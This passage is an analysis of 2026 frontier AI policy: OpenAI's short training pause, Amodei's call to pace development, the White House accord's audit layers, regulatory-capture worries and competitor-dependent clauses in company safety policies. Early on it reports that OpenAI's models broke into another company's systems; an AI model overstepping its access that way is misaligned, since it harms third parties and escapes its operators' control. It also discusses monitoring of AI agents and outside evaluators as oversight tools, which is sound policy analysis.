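According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026), Altman said that the industry should coordinate on shared safety standards but that OpenAI was acting independently for now. This seems to contradict the idea that a company will slow down only if its rivals do. But OpenAI also had reasons of its own to pause, since its models had broken into another company's systems and a second break-in would probably have hurt OpenAI more than anyone else.

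The pause was also short. In Gan's racing model, a month's delay reduces a developer's payoff by 2.75 percent, so a two-week delay would reduce it by about 1.4 percent. OpenAI launched Astra in early September. Leaving the largest run on hold may have hurt OpenAI more, but the company didn't publish how much that run would have contributed.

OpenAI seems to have announced the two-week pause when it was over or nearly over, so rivals had little chance to join. They also could not verify that OpenAI had paused.

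### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September Amodei published the essay calling on the industry to pace the frontier. Amodei wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. By 2026 researchers could learn a great deal from them, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei proposed three steps:

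1. Each leading company lets outside evaluators work inside it, with access like an employee's, to check that it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did. That step makes a slowdown easier to verify but does not itself slow development. The second step limits speed, and it depends on other companies and on governments.

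Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Musk wrote that "Dario is right." Hassabis said the essay pointed to the "right path forward" and linked it to his earlier proposal for an industry body that would test models before release (Sharma, *From AI race to AI brakes*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia didn't accept the call to slow down (Expansión, *Queremos asegurarnos de que sea seguro*, 2026).

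The supporters wanted different things. Amodei asked for government help because competition law restricts what rivals can agree on, and companies that jointly limit how fast they improve their products can look like a cartel. Altman saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work on shared standards, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Both may be right, since companies can probably share safety methods more easily than they can agree to limit the pace of development.

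Musk had suggested in July that competitors review each other's models before release. This would shorten the monitoring lag, but it would also show developers exactly how close they were. In models by Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al., two bitter rivals can become more reckless when they learn they are nearly tied. An outside evaluator could check safeguards without giving rivals that information.

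### An accord without a speed limit

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, seventeen days after the essay. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company is to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of the whole system. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but didn't sign.

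The accord isn't legally enforceable, and Gan points out that it has no penalties and doesn't address speed. It committed OpenAI and Anthropic to little that was new, because both had already promised to let in outside evaluators. Meta hadn't made that promise in its reply to Amodei, so the accord may have been a bigger commitment for Meta.

The accord also does little to help rivals observe each other. The auditors report to a company's own board, so competitors learn that an audit happened only if the company tells them. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop standards, and those meetings could become a way to share more information.

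Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start," while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. On the day of the signing, OpenAI launched a new personal assistant and other products designed to make AI more independent.

### What changed besides the words

OpenAI made the clearest measurable changes. Besides the pause, it expanded its monitoring of AI agents, which adds about 20 percent to the compute used by the activity it monitors. OpenAI also acknowledged that stricter security had brought significant costs and delays to its research. In late September it held back another model over safety concerns, Expansión reports.

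Without figures for staff or compute, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's total safety effort rose. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company shifted resources toward safety. The Financial Times, however, reported that OpenAI had dissolved the central team that assessed catastrophic risks, which OpenAI denied.

Anthropic called for slower progress while its own progress was speeding up, as METR found in October. This doesn't show that Anthropic broke a promise, since Amodei's essay was only weeks old by then. Jon Benton, who had recently left Anthropic, accused AI companies of "underinvesting in safety."

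### Whom a common rule protects

Critics suspected that leading companies wanted rules that would protect their lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to go public when he called for a slowdown. Karpf agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but doesn't think the industry should regulate itself. Fudenberg and Koh cite other critics, including the writer Cory Doctorow, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits.

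Amodei argues that some problems need rules that "bind everyone," because any company that is careful alone puts itself at a disadvantage. Lawfare notes that he wants governments to step in only where markets fail, such as when companies face a collective action problem. In that case, all of them would gain from holding back together, as in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, but none would gain from doing so alone.

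Both sides can be right about the same rule, so its design matters more than the motives behind it. If every developer may advance only at the same fixed rate, a developer six months behind the leader can't close the gap while the limit lasts. If the rule instead caps capability and raises the cap as safety work advances, the leader has to wait at the cap and the other developer can catch up. Amodei's second step refers to limits on the rate of progress, so the critics have some reason for their suspicion.

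Exemptions for small companies don't fully settle the dispute over compliance costs. Lawfare describes proposals to apply a rule only to developers with at least \$500 million in annual revenue, but start-ups dispute that this would spare them the costs. Costs would also jump at the threshold. A \$10 million compliance bill would take 2 percent of revenue from a company that had just reached the threshold, but only 0.02 percent from one with \$50 billion in revenue.

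Secrecy can favor large companies. In August 2026 the White House reviewed its AI model testing framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but didn't publish it. Nolan (2026) reports that critics worry this could give some companies a head start, since developers who haven't seen the tests can't prepare for them.

Government action has sometimes worked against the leading developers. Earlier in 2026, the US government blocked new models from Anthropic and OpenAI on national security grounds but did not restrict developers with less powerful models. Both companies complied until the government reversed the orders.

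### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each written safety policies that refer to their competitors. These clauses turn the general worry about falling behind into a stated condition:

| Policy | Condition | What the company would need to observe |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | It "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | How dangerous the rival's system is and what protects it |
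| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, 2025 | Its adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones | Which rivals have similar measures and whether they follow them |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, February 2026 | It would delay development if it believed that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant | Whether any rival has a stronger model, including an unreleased one |

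OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. Before lowering its requirements, the company has to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and conclude that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. Rivals would at least learn from the announcement what OpenAI had done.

Anthropic's earlier policy had a clause more like OpenAI's. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. The 2026 version instead makes restraint depend on Anthropic being ahead of its rivals. A company that can't see its rivals' unreleased models may not know whether it is ahead, and it has a commercial reason to conclude that it isn't.

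The clauses in OpenAI's and Google's policies make safeguards strategic complements, since one developer's lower standards can give another a reason to lower its own. If a developer lowers its safeguards because it wrongly concludes that a rival lacks comparable ones, others may then lower theirs. A developer with four rivals and a 10 percent chance each year of misjudging any given one has a 34 percent chance of making at least one such error that year, if the errors are independent. A shortage or an accident could raise that chance, because rivals may change their safeguards suddenly and explain the change only later.

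Anyone can test a released model to see whether it refuses dangerous requests. It is much harder to tell from outside how well a company guards its model against theft, or whether it monitors its agents during training. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit could check both. If the companies also let those evaluators tell rivals only about safeguards, a developer could learn whether a rival had met its condition without learning how close the race was.
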